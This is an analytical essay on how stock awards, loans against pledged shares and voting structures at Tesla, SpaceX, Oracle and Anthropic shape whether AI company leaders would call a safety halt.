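One of the earlier calculations assumed that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, an extra $1 billion would mean about as much to Musk, who has $890 billion, as an extra $1,100 would to someone with $1 million.

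Some founders also work without pay. Musk takes no salary from Tesla, and *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates among founders who went without compensation. This is only weak evidence that they don't care about money, because a salary of a few million dollars is trivial to someone whose shares can gain or lose billions in a day.

*Tornetta v. Musk*, the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling on Musk's 2018 Tesla award, contains the best-known argument that a founder's existing shares are incentive enough. Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla when the board approved the award, so every $50 billion of growth in its market value would make him more than $10 billion richer even without the award. He had also said he intended to stay involved with Tesla for the rest of his life. The directors never asked whether they needed the award to keep him or to make Tesla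 grow.

Tesla's 2018 award offered Elon Musk up to $55.8 billion if the company's market value rose from about $50 billion to $650 billion and it met revenue or profit targets. Ignoring dilution, the same growth would have added about $131 billion to the shares he already owned. About 70% of his possible gain would therefore have come without the award.

McCormick also drew on a brief by Charles Elson, a professor who traced stock pay to the rise of professional managers who had little of their own money in their companies. A founder who owns a fifth of the shares already has a great deal of money in the company.

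The Delaware Supreme Court later restored the award, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on the outcome of the case. The argument's main limitation is that the directors had the burden of proof. The trial court found only that they had failed to show the award was necessary, not that it had no effect on Musk. An extra $55.8 billion might still have made him work harder or take more risk.

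### Why it may matter anyway

Boards can make awards large enough to matter even to very rich people. At the last market-value step, Musk's 2025 award would be worth about $818 billion to him, nearly doubling his present fortune. A halt could also cost a founder far more than $1 billion. In the 25% fall in share prices considered earlier, leaders would lose up to a quarter of their net worth. If each doubling of wealth had the same value, losing a quarter would hurt a billionaire as much as a millionaire. For personal comfort, that seems doubtful, since the billionaire's daily life would hardly change.

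However, some founders want money for projects that could absorb almost any amount. McCormick found that Musk saw his Tesla pay as a way to fund a colony on Mars, which he believed he had a moral obligation to support. He considered working at Tesla worthwhile only if it produced more money for that goal. He also saw Mars as protection against AI wiping out humanity. A founder with these beliefs could sincerely fear AI and still want revenue from AI products to keep growing.

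Musk warned Tesla's board that he might pursue other interests unless he received at least 25% of the votes and payment for past work, which suggests that the 2025 award mattered to him. In a letter in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of 27 October, board chair Robyn Denholm warned shareholders that Musk might give up his executive position and that Tesla could lose significant value without him.

This threat is hard to evaluate. Musk testified in the Delaware case that he would have stayed at Tesla even if shareholders had rejected the 2018 award. That testimony undermined his own side's argument that Tesla needed the award to keep him, so it is more believable than a threat that strengthened his position in a negotiation. But he could have changed his mind by 2025, when he was also running xAI and the court had cancelled his earlier award. Shareholders approved the new award, so nobody found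 out whether he would have left.

### Money, control, recognition and attention

Even if Musk meant the threat, we can't infer from it what he wanted from the award. Tesla's directors have suggested several motives, and a halt would affect each one differently.

| What the award provides | How a one-year halt could affect it |
|---|---|
| Money | Lowers the value of the shares and the chance of earning more |
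| Control | Delays the votes that come with each tranche |
| Status or a sense of fairness | Makes a missed target look like failure, unless others see the halt as an achievement |
| A reason to spend time at one company | Makes work at another company relatively more rewarding |

Denholm told CNBC that the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence", and that the board would have given Musk the votes without the pay if it could. In an earlier interview filed by Tesla, she said it was "a little bit weird talking about the dollars". But she was trying to persuade shareholders to approve an award worth up to $1 trillion, so she had good reason to play down the money. She also told CNBC that the delayed payout would encourage Musk to stay, which would be a weak incentive if he had little interest in the money.

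A halt could delay Musk's control over Tesla shares without delaying the money. If it caused him to earn a tranche in 2029 instead of 2028, the shares would still vest in March 2033, but he would get the votes a year later because he can vote shares as soon as he earns them.

Musk says he wants control partly for safety reasons. According to Denholm, he wants enough influence to ensure that "bad things can't happen with the AI". He told investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could then remove him. If we take this at face value, more votes could make a halt easier, because he could stop selling robots without fearing for his job. But the award gives him those votes only if Tesla keeps growing, so a founder who wanted control to make AI safer might put off a halt until he had earned enough votes.

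His demand to be paid for past work suggests that he is motivated more by fairness, because a reward cannot motivate work that someone has already done. But the shares would also bring him money and votes, so the demand doesn't rule out those motives.

Musk's attention is a separate problem because he runs more than one company. In the Delaware case, the directors argued that without the 2018 award he would spend more time at SpaceX. McCormick asked why, in that case, they hadn't required him to spend a minimum amount of time at Tesla. When CNBC asked Denholm a similar question about the 2025 award, she replied that Musk could not meet its targets without focusing on Tesla. SpaceX has since given him enormous awards of its own, which probably weaken any incentive from the 2025 award to spend time at Tesla. A halt at Tesla could weaken that incentive further.

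### What directors and investors think

Boards believe that pay is one of the things that motivate chief executives, but not the most important. For *CEO compensation* (2023), Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed 203 non-executive directors of UK-listed companies and 159 institutional investors in late 2020, then interviewed 14 of them. The table shows how many respondents considered each factor important in motivating a chief executive to perform strongly, among the 181 directors and 139 investors who answered that question.

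| Motivation | Directors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 92% | 91% |
| Personal reputation | 91% | 96% |
| Bonuses, stock or future pay rises | 76% | 68% |
| Competition in the industry | 62% | 67% |
| The overall level of pay | 55% | 37% |
| The chance to move to a bigger company | 18% | 46% |
| The risk of dismissal | 11% | 25% |

Still, 89% of directors and 87% of investors said companies offer variable pay to motivate the chief executive to improve long-term shareholder value. The interviews and written comments suggest that pay motivates mainly as a form of recognition. Chief executives can already afford what they want, but they think good performance deserves a reward, and they judge what is fair by their own contribution and their peers' pay. Denying them that reward could weaken their intrinsic motivation.

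According to Edmans and colleagues, new pay can matter even to a chief executive who already owns a lot of stock, which offers a reply to McCormick's argument about existing holdings. A rising share price makes a founder richer, but a new award also shows the founder and the public that the board values their work. This recognition could help explain why Musk wanted the 2018 award so much when he already had a huge stake.

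The survey records what directors and investors believe, however, not what chief executives do. Directors may like to think they have hired someone who cares about more than money. Of the directors who said outside pressure had forced them to offer less pay, 42% reported that the chief executive was less motivated and 41% saw no adverse effects.

Applying the results to AI founders takes some guesswork, because most large British companies have hired chief executives. If directors think reputation and intrinsic motivation matter most even for hired managers, the same seems likely for founders with far more money. The recall study offers some support, since founders in it seemed largely unaffected by stock options.

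### What this means for a halt

If money barely matters to a founder, a growth award does little to discourage a halt, and neither cancelling it nor adding a safety bonus would do much to encourage one. Boards can't reasonably argue that a trillion-dollar growth award has no effect on founders but that a much smaller payment for caution would.

A founder who doesn't care about money may still be very unwilling to halt. Respondents to the survey worried that intrinsic motivation could lead chief executives to expand the business for its own sake or pursue research out of scientific curiosity, even when this hurt shareholders. Someone who has spent years trying to build the world's most capable AI might want to finish it regardless of pay. Concern for reputation could make a founder more or less willing to halt, depending on whether they were more afraid of causing a disaster or of falling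 behind a rival.

Pay probably influences the people around the founder more than it influences the founder. A hired executive with $20 million in savings and a $50 million award would lose more than 70% of that wealth if a halt made the award worthless. Executives like those who received Meta's new stock options can influence how much testing a model gets and how serious a problem sounds by the time the founder hears about it. A growth award could therefore make a halt less likely even if the founder had no interest in money.

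Employees far below the top executives also receive stock. In a podcast transcript included in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) of 17 October, the investment analyst Sam Korus said that every Tesla employee has stock as an incentive. A halt could hurt an engineer who hopes to buy a house with those shares much more than it would hurt Musk.

The directors who might have to overrule a founder can also have a lot of money at stake. McCormick found that Denholm had earned most of her wealth from serving on Tesla's board. Denholm described the $280 million she received from selling some of her Tesla options in 2021 and 2022 as "life-changing". A later halt could not take that money back, but her gains show that Tesla stock can matter greatly to a director even if another billion means little to Musk.

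### Whether a milestone can change a founder's goals

A founder who doesn't need the money might still want to hit the target. Antonio Gracias, one of the directors who negotiated the 2018 award, said the board wanted milestones that would give Musk the "dopamine hits" he needed. Denholm has likewise said that Musk is "motivated by audacious goals". If they are right, an award that defines success as a million robots delivered could make halting at 900,000 feel like failure to him, whatever the shares were worth.

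To show that a milestone changed a founder's goals, we would need to see it lead them to do something they weren't already trying to do. Musk's past awards provide little evidence of this. His 2009 award included milestones for completing Model S prototypes and building 10,000 of the cars, but three years earlier he had published a plan to use the money from Tesla's first sports car to develop more affordable models.

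The 2025 milestones also seem to follow Musk's existing plans. Denholm described the award as "bringing to life" the strategy Tesla published that September. According to Tesla, the board committee met Musk more than ten times to learn what motivated him and what he wanted to do over the coming years.

Operational targets can be added to a stock award for accounting reasons. Tesla's finance chief recommended them for the 2018 award on those grounds, and the director leading the negotiations questioned whether they were needed. The targets required certain levels of revenue or profit and did not name any products. Tesla was still worth more than $1 trillion by the end of 2021.

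Milestones could still make a founder move faster towards goals they already have. The investor Cathie Wood hoped the 2025 award would encourage Musk to speed up Tesla's move into humanoid robots, although she thought he was motivated by much more than money. An incentive to move faster would be enough to discourage a halt, since halting means accepting a slower pace.

The succession plan that Musk must develop to earn the last two tranches of the 2025 award could eventually provide a better test. McCormick found that neither he nor Tesla had identified a possible successor before 2021. If he produces a serious plan mainly because the award requires it, that would suggest pay terms can get even a very rich founder to do something he would otherwise put off.

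## Borrowing against shares and the risk of a margin call

A founder whose shares lose $5 billion in value after a halt does not have to pay anyone, and the shares may recover. But if the founder has borrowed against them, a large enough fall lets the bank demand money.

Founders borrow against their shares instead of selling them because, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock*, a sale triggers capital gains tax and reduces the founder's voting control. The tax is heavy on shares that cost a founder almost nothing decades ago. A loan avoids the tax, possibly permanently, because American heirs generally owe no capital gains tax on gains made before they inherited. A founder who borrows also keeps any further rise in the share price.

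### How a pledged loan works

The bank lends a fraction of the pledged shares' market value. Dagens PS's *Pappa Ellison lånade miljarder så sonen kunde köpa Warner Bros* (2026) reports that, according to bankers and analysts who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the fraction is usually about half for a stock as easy to trade as Oracle, but can be 30% or less when the holding is very large. A bank has good reason to lend less against a huge block because it would struggle to sell the shares without driving down the price.

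As the share price falls, the loan grows relative to the collateral. Loan agreements commonly set a ratio at which the bank can make a margin call. The price fall that triggers the call is:

fall = 1 − (loan-to-value ratio at the start ÷ ratio that triggers a call)

Suppose the bank can make a margin call once the loan reaches 70% of the collateral's value. A loan that started at 50% reaches that point after the shares fall 29%, and a loan that started at 30% reaches it after they fall 57%.

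Now take a founder who pledges 100 million shares at $100 each and borrows $5 billion. The price drops to $70, so the collateral is worth $7 billion and the loan is 71% of it. If the bank wants the ratio back at 50%, the founder can repay $1.5 billion in cash or pledge another $3 billion of shares. A founder who can do neither has to sell $3 billion of the pledged shares, which is 43% of them, and use the proceeds to pay down the loan. (Tax on the sale would push the number higher.)

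Sales on that scale can lower the price again, which shrinks the remaining collateral and may trigger margin calls on other loans. Osipov, in *Larry Ellison pledged Oracle stock on loans*, describes this as the main danger to Oracle's other shareholders. Oracle's fundraising gives a rough idea of how investors react to a big sale. In early November 2026 the company announced that it would sell $10 billion of new shares at an 11.2% discount and raise another $10 billion in bonds, and its stock fell 8.8% that day, according to Dagens PS's *Larry Ellison förlorar 100 miljarder*. Investors were also reacting to Oracle's need for the money, so a founder's sale of the same size might lower the price less, or more if traders knew the seller had no choice.

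### Why a halt is worse for a borrower

Suppose the fall from $100 to $70 followed a safety halt, and the price returned to $100 a year later. A founder with no loan would have lost nothing. The founder who had to sell would own about 57 million shares, worth $5.7 billion, and still owe $2 billion, leaving $3.7 billion compared with $5 billion before the halt. That founder would have lost $1.3 billion despite the recovery, because the margin call forced the sale of shares while the price was low.

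The effect depends heavily on how close the loan is to triggering a margin call. If a halt cuts the share price by 20%, a loan at 40% of the collateral's value rises to 50%, which is too low for a margin call. A loan at 60% rises to 75%, and the bank can demand money. A slump in AI stocks can therefore make a founder less willing to halt, even if the amount borrowed hasn't changed, because a smaller further fall would trigger a margin call.

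Borrowing can also weaken a leader's financial reason to fear a disaster. In the earlier break-even example, a leader with $20 billion of stock gained from a halt that cut the price by 20% only if the accident risk was above 20%. Suppose the same leader has borrowed $8 billion and spent it. Net of the debt, the leader would have $8 billion after halting, or $12 billion after carrying on without an accident. If an accident would bankrupt the leader, the leader gains from halting only if the risk is above 33%, because the bank would bear part of the loss. If the $8 billion is instead in safe investments, the threshold returns to 20%.

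### Larry Ellison's pledges

Ellison is the clearest large case. Oracle (2025) reported in its September proxy statement that he had pledged 346 million shares. Ehsan reports from the newer proxy statement that Ellison had pledged 413 million by September 2026, or about 36% of the 1,158,375,174 shares he beneficially owned. The pledged shares make up nearly 14% of Oracle and were worth about $57 billion at the 25 September price of $137.10.

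The increase came while Ellison was helping his son David's company, Paramount Skydance, buy Warner Bros. Discovery for $111 billion. The family committed $47 billion in equity, about $24 billion of it from three Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison pledges $9.2 billion more in Oracle shares for loans*. In September 2026 Ellison announced a plan to sell up to $7.5 billion of Oracle stock, then quickly cancelled it. The Wall Street Journal linked his loans to the takeover. Oracle says they fund "outside personal business ventures" and does not name Warner Bros.

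According to Dagens PS, the Journal found that Ellison had expanded his borrowing from Citigroup, HSBC, JPMorgan, UBS and BNP Paribas. On 25 September and 1 October, shortly before the deal closed, he pledged SpaceX and Paramount Skydance shares for the first time. Ehsan's account of the Journal's report differs, listing the new collateral as SpaceX and Tesla shares, and adds that the companies had not confirmed the pledges.

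Nobody outside the arrangement knows how much Ellison owes. California filings that the Journal reviewed show his pledges of Oracle shares rising from about 30 million to 87 million in a year, but those figures leave out banks that don't state a number. All 413 million pledged shares together don't establish how much he owes either, because, as Osipov notes, a pledge may cover money that the borrower could draw but hasn't. If Ellison had borrowed 30% of those shares' September value, he would owe about $17 billion, or about $28 billion if he had borrowed 50%.

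### Did the November fall trigger a margin call?

No margin call on Ellison had become public by early December 2026. Oracle closed at about $102 on 20 November and opened at $110.77 on 1 December, after a one-year low of $99.34, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Corporation $ORCL Stock*. Whether those prices were low enough for a call depends on the terms of his loans and when he took them out. The table again assumes a call at 70%.

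| Oracle's share price when he borrowed | Call on a 30% loan | Call on a 50% loan |
|---|---|---|
| $137.10 (25 September 2026) | Below $59 | Below $98 |
| $250 (about the highest price of the past year) | Below $107 | Below $179 |

On these assumptions, a 50% loan from late September 2026 came within $2 a share of a margin call. Loans made near the year's high would have triggered a call at either ratio, unless Ellison had since repaid part of them or added shares. But he had pledged most of his 413 million shares by September 2025, and some of the loans may be years old, made when Oracle's stock was much cheaper, which would make them safer.

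The lack of news is weak evidence that no margin call occurred. Ellison would normally have to report a forced sale of Oracle shares on a Form 4, so a large one would be hard to hide. But he could have met a call quietly, with cash or by pledging more shares, and Oracle usually updates its count of his pledged shares only once a year.

### The boards' reply

Oracle bans its directors and executive officers from pledging company shares, but makes an exception for Ellison. Its governance committee, a group of independent directors, reviews his arrangements every quarter. It has concluded that they pose no material risk to the company or its shareholders, mainly because the board believes he could repay the loans without using the pledged shares.

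Ellison had about 745 million unpledged Oracle shares in September 2026, worth $76 billion even at $102 each. If he owed $28 billion and gradually pledged all his Oracle shares, the price would have to fall to about $35, roughly a quarter of the September price, before the loan reached 70% of the collateral's value. A safety halt at one AI developer seems very unlikely to cause a drop that large by itself.

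However, most of Ellison's other wealth would fall at the same time. Oracle stock made up about 80% of his fortune in spring 2026, according to Osipov. Oracle points out that he owns more than 4,600 times as many shares as its rules require, but that figure includes the pledged shares, and Oracle stock is least useful as a backup when its price has fallen. The new collateral only partly spreads the risk, since SpaceX depends on AI too. Paramount's business is very different, but by 21 October the company, now called Skydance, was already trading 41% below the $12 price of its new shares. Jawad Hussain, a credit analyst at S&P, told Bloomberg that the problem would come if Paramount did badly while Oracle's shares fell sharply, because both rest on the same assets.

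This nearly happened in December 2025. Oracle's shares fell 11% in a day and Ellison lost $24.9 billion on paper, just as he had committed to backing his son's bid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle Drop Pressures Ellison After Warner Bros. Backstop Pledge* (2025).

Oracle also stresses that Ellison has term loans, which run for a fixed period, and that he is not allowed to hold the shares in a margin account, where a broker can often sell a customer's stock without waiting for the customer to respond. Term loans probably give him more time and room to negotiate. They don't rule out margin calls, because a term loan can also require the borrower to keep the collateral above a certain value, and Oracle has not published the terms.

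He has few ways to protect himself shortly before a halt. Oracle forbids its employees and directors to buy options or other contracts that would offset a fall in its shares. Any new pledge needs advance clearance and must comply with the insider-trading policy. As with selling shares, he would have to reduce the debt before knowing that a halt was coming. Since a halt at OpenAI would hurt him most, the loans mainly give him a reason to want Oracle's customers not to halt.

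### Tesla's limit

Tesla lets its directors and officers pledge their shares but limits how much they can borrow against them. Under a policy in its 2023 proxy statement, Musk's loans against Tesla stock could not exceed $3.5 billion or 25% of the value of the pledged shares, whichever was lower. The limit for other directors and officers was 15% of the value of their pledged shares. Oracle's description of its policy doesn't mention such a limit for Ellison.

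If a loan equals 25% of the value of the pledged shares, the share price would have to fall by 64% before the loan reached 70% of its collateral. The dollar limit allows a much larger fall for Musk. He had more than 200 million Tesla shares pledged in 2023, and the same number would have been worth at least $75 billion in October 2026. A $3.5 billion loan would be less than 5% of that, so the price could fall by more than 90% before a margin call at 70%. If Musk is still within the limit, his Tesla loans give him almost no extra reason to avoid a halt. The policy doesn't cover loans against his SpaceX shares, which are now worth much more than his Tesla stake.

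Capping the loan protects against a margin call better than capping the number of shares pledged, because pledging more shares for the same debt makes a call less likely. Ellison's extra 67 million pledged shares could mean either that he borrowed more or that his banks wanted more collateral for the same debt.

### Research on pledging

Dou, Masulis and Zein studied pledging by company insiders in Taiwan in a 2019 paper, *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral for Personal Loans*. Companies whose insiders pledge shares may also differ in other ways, so the researchers used a change in the law that discouraged pledging for reasons unrelated to any one company. They concluded that pledging reduces shareholders' wealth, and that margin calls after severe price falls make a further crash more likely.

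They also found that companies whose insiders had pledged shares took less risk, apparently because the insiders feared a margin call and the loss of control that could follow. This suggests that a pledge does not always make a leader reckless. An AI leader with large loans might avoid a dangerous launch for the same reason. But a halt that investors dislike could also lower the share price, and would do so immediately, while the accident it prevents might never have happened. A borrower who mainly wants to avoid a margin call in the next few months would probably delay the halt.

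## Pay awards as a route to voting control

A stock award can give its holder more votes, sometimes years before the holder can sell the shares, whereas a founder who has to sell shares to repay a loan loses votes as well as money. Votes matter for a safety halt because shareholders elect the directors, who can normally dismiss the chief executive.

The type of award determines when the executive gets voting rights. Restricted stock usually carries votes from the day the company issues it, but options carry none until the executive exercises them. Musk's Tesla award is unusual because he gets the votes when he earns a tranche, before it vests.

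### The votes in Musk's Tesla award

Musk is already the registered owner of all 423.7 million shares in the award. But under a voting agreement that Tesla filed with the award, he cannot choose how to vote the shares he hasn't earned. He has given Tesla's corporate secretary an irrevocable proxy, meaning authority he cannot withdraw to vote those shares for him. The secretary must vote them in the same proportions as all the other votes. If the other votes are 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the secretary splits the unearned shares the same way.

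Under the proxy, the unearned shares are voted in the same proportions as the other shares, including Musk's, so they don't change the result. Some are voted the way he votes, but only in proportion to his existing share of the vote. His influence grows when the directors certify a tranche, because he can then vote its 35.3 million shares as he likes.

His vote count also depends on whether he has exercised the restored 2018 options. The table assumes that he owns about 413 million shares outright, as he did in September 2025, that he forfeited the interim award when he got the options back, and that the number of other shares stays at its January 2026 level.

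| Tranches earned | Musk's votes if he hasn't exercised the 2018 options | Musk's votes if he has exercised them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 20.3% |
| One | 13.7% | 21.1% |
| Six | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| Seven | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Twelve | 22.9% | 28.8% |

If he exercised the options, he would pass 25% on earning the seventh tranche, which requires a market value of $5 trillion. Without them, he would not pass 25% even if he earned the whole award.

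His voting share could fall again at vesting, because he may give up shares to cover the $334.09 offset and his taxes. If all twelve tranches vested at a market value of $8.5 trillion, the offset would take about 15% of the shares. If he then surrendered 37% of the rest for federal income tax, he would hold 25.1% of the votes, almost exactly the share he had asked for.

He could keep more votes by paying in cash, but the offset alone would be about $142 billion. The agreement generally forbids him to pledge vested shares, except to pay the offset or the tax. A leader who wants to keep every vote could therefore borrow a very large sum against his shares and risk a margin call.

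Musk loses the votes on earned shares if he resigns before they vest, but keeps them if Tesla dismisses him without cause. If the board removed him to impose a halt, he might then be Tesla's largest shareholder and campaign to replace the directors.

### Musk's argument for 25%

In a January 2024 post on X, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which he described as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". He later told investors he was worried about a "robot army" and again asked for strong influence rather than control.

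The arithmetic broadly supports his description. If every share votes, defeating Musk in a simple-majority vote takes 57% of the other votes when he has 12.8%, two-thirds when he has 25%, and 70% when he has 28.8%. If many small shareholders didn't vote, his opponents would need a larger majority of the other votes cast, but they could still win.

The extra votes would protect Musk if he halted robot sales against investors' wishes, and equally if he refused to halt them when the danger was obvious to everyone else. His argument works as a safety argument only if he is more likely than the other shareholders to recognise the danger, and to act on it when doing so would cost him billions.

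### SpaceX's ten-vote shares

Musk's standard that it should be possible to overturn him does not apply at SpaceX. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the June 2026 initial public offering, he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* estimated that he would have 82.4% afterwards, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed that they did, so the 82.3% estimate applies.

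Musk's two awards, for the Mars colony and for computing in space, add up to about 1.3 billion Class B shares with 13 billion votes. He already has a majority of the votes, and the awards can protect it against dilution, the loss of voting share when a company issues new stock. SpaceX might issue a lot of stock if it bought another company, such as Tesla.

JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) puts Musk's Class B holding at about 5.22 billion shares. If that figure and his 82.3% voting share exclude the award shares, earning all of them would raise his voting share to about 85%, roughly where it was before the offering. If they include the award shares, losing all of them would reduce it to about 78%. He would keep his majority either way. Even if he received no more shares, SpaceX would have to issue over 40 billion new Class A shares, more than three times its total share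 count, to bring his voting share below half.

Missing a target at SpaceX would hardly affect Musk's control, unlike at Tesla. A halt could cost him a great deal of money, but he has almost no reason to avoid one for the sake of votes.

The rules for electing directors protect Musk even more than the awards do. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that Class B holders, voting separately, can elect and remove 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk will choose that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

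Class B shares become ordinary Class A shares when they pass to anyone outside Musk's family and certain permitted entities. Selling them therefore reduces his votes, but it also reduces the number of Class B shares. Other people own only 6.4% of Class B, so Musk could sell more than 90% of his Class B shares and still outvote the other Class B holders. He would then have only about a fifth of the combined vote but would still choose most of the board.

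Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, according to Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* reports that Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors could vote to stop training Grok, but they could not dismiss Musk if he ignored the vote, and he could replace most of them.

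Fortune (2026) reported that investment officials wrote to SpaceX before the offering to complain that public shareholders would bear most of the economic risk but have no real say. At the time, the officials expected Musk to have 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Their complaint is about shareholders' money, and giving those shareholders more votes would not necessarily make a halt more likely, but it would give someone other than Musk the power to demand one.

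### Anthropic's control without pay

Anthropic's founders also have special voting power, but they did not get it through a stock award and cannot lose it by missing a target. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in the company's prospectus. Two of them, Class F and Class T, consist of one share each and carry no right to profits.

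A company owned by the seven founders holds Anthropic's Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, and issuing new stock cannot dilute that percentage. Each founder who remains a member of the holding company gets one vote on how to use the share, however much Anthropic stock they own, according to Financial Express. Dario Amodei could therefore give away nearly all of his roughly 1.4% stake in Anthropic without weakening his say over the Class F share. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

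The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust has five seats for independent trustees, four of them filled in October 2026. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Because Class T carries no economic rights, the trust loses nothing on it if a halt lowers the share price, whereas directors who hold a lot of company stock would lose money.

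If Amodei ordered a year-long halt, public investors who wanted to end it could not win a general vote without the founders, because they hold at most 49.9% of that vote. Even with every founder's support, they could elect only a minority of the directors. The trust, however, could end the halt by choosing directors who disagreed with Amodei and were willing to dismiss him.

If Amodei refused to halt, the other founders could outvote him on the Class F share, but that alone would not give them a majority of the board. The trust could elect directors who would order a halt and replace him if he ignored it, and the founders could not use Class F to keep those directors off the board.

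Public investors could have more influence if the founders disagreed. When no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Seven founders voting for or against a proposal cannot tie, but if one left, the remaining six could. The public vote would then in effect decide a tied matter, although the trust would still choose most of the directors.

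These powers are useful only if the trust knows about a danger and wants to act. The trustees do not run the company, so they probably depend heavily on directors and staff to tell them about worrying test results. The training delay in November 2026 did not test the arrangement, because Amodei announced the delay himself.

| | Tesla | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's voting power | 12.8% or 20.3%, depending on the 2018 options; up to 28.8% if he earns every tranche | 82.3% | One of seven votes on a share with 50.1% |
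| Could missing pay targets reduce it? | Yes | Slightly at most | No |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The board | Class B holders, which in practice means Musk | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| Could public shareholders end a halt by voting? | Yes, by replacing directors | No | Not without help from the trust |

### When control makes a halt more likely

Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes partly to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people cited in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Those votes could help a leader who wants to halt for safety, because investors who have just lost a quarter of their money may act against the leader before they know whether the leader was right about the danger.

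But shareholders usually act slowly. A six-week training delay would probably end before they could vote on it. Under the staggered three-year terms that Tesla's directors still served in November 2025, shareholders could need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. Voting control seems most useful to a leader who halts training for a year or more, or who would otherwise avoid even a short halt for fear of losing the job later.

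The drawback of voting control is that other people lose the power to impose a halt. Suppose a company faces ten dangers over several years, each serious enough to justify a long halt. The leader recognises six of them and stops, but investors would force an early restart in two of those cases unless the leader controlled the votes. An independent board with the power to overrule the leader would order a halt in three of the four cases the leader missed. The company would therefore halt properly six times with a controlling leader and seven times without one. If the board would have caught only one of the missed dangers, control would be better, by six proper halts to five.

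So control helps when investors would reverse more justified halts than directors would impose. Whether they would depends on the leader's judgement, on how much the directors know, and on whether the directors would lose money themselves. (The example leaves out unnecessary halts, which a controlling leader could also prolong.)

A leader's finances matter more to the decision to halt as the leader's voting control increases. A leader who could be fired for ignoring a danger has a reason to halt even when halting is expensive. At SpaceX, Musk does not face that threat from the board or public shareholders, so the decision depends much more on his own beliefs and what he stands to lose.

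The medical device study gives some reason for caution about control, since chief executives with larger ownership stakes were slower to recall dangerous products. But a larger stake normally brings more votes as well as more money at risk, and the study does not separate the two. Technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Those returns are a reasonable answer to investors who fear losing money under a controlling founder, but they do not show whether the founder would stop a dangerous project.

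A safer design would let independent people impose a halt but not end one that the leader had ordered. None of these three companies has that arrangement. Anthropic comes closest, because the trust has no shares of its own to protect and can act against a chief executive who won't stop. But it could use the same power to replace a chief executive who had stopped.

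## Shareholder votes, proxy advisers and courts

Shareholders may have to approve a large executive stock award before it takes effect, and at most big American companies they also vote on executive pay every year. If they think an award was unfair to the company, they can ask a court to cancel it. In principle, any of these checks could stop an award that makes an executive less willing to call a safety halt.

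| Check | When it happens | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to approve a stock plan or award | Before the plan or award takes effect | Block it | Change single terms, or cancel the award years later |
| Say-on-pay vote | Usually every year, after the board has granted the pay | Put pressure on the board | Cancel or reduce any pay |
| Lawsuit | After the grant, often for years | Cancel the award or order another remedy | Protect outsiders whom the award might put at risk |

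### How boards get round a vote

A Nasdaq listing rule required Tesla to get shareholders' approval for Musk's 2025 award. Texas law, which governs the company, would have let directors without a personal interest in the award approve it on their own, according to *Proxy Paper Tesla, Inc* (2025), a report the proxy adviser Glass Lewis wrote for its clients before the vote. The award would not have taken effect if most votes had gone against it.

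A board doesn't always need a separate shareholder vote for each award, because shareholders often approve a stock plan with a pool of shares that the board can grant later. Tesla's directors drew on such a pool for Musk's interim award of 96 million shares in August 2025, which nearly emptied it, although it also supplied other employees. They then asked shareholders to approve, in a single vote, 60 million new shares for employees and a reserve of 208 million for Musk. Glass Lewis would have supported the employees' shares on their own, but shareholders who objected to Musk's reserve had to reject both.

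Say-on-pay votes are advisory, so a company can lose one and still pay its executives in full. Boards can also disregard advisory votes on other matters. At Tesla, over 54% of votes in 2024 supported a shareholder proposal to elect every director annually, but the board still had not proposed the change by the 2025 meeting. Shareholders backed the idea again that November, against the board's recommendation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*.

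Shareholders who want more than an advisory vote on pay can vote against the directors who set it. Glass Lewis recommended voting against Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, one of the two directors on the committee that designed Musk's award.

### Tesla's November 2025 vote

ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, told investors to reject the 2025 award, but over 75% of votes cast were in favour, according to Meridian.

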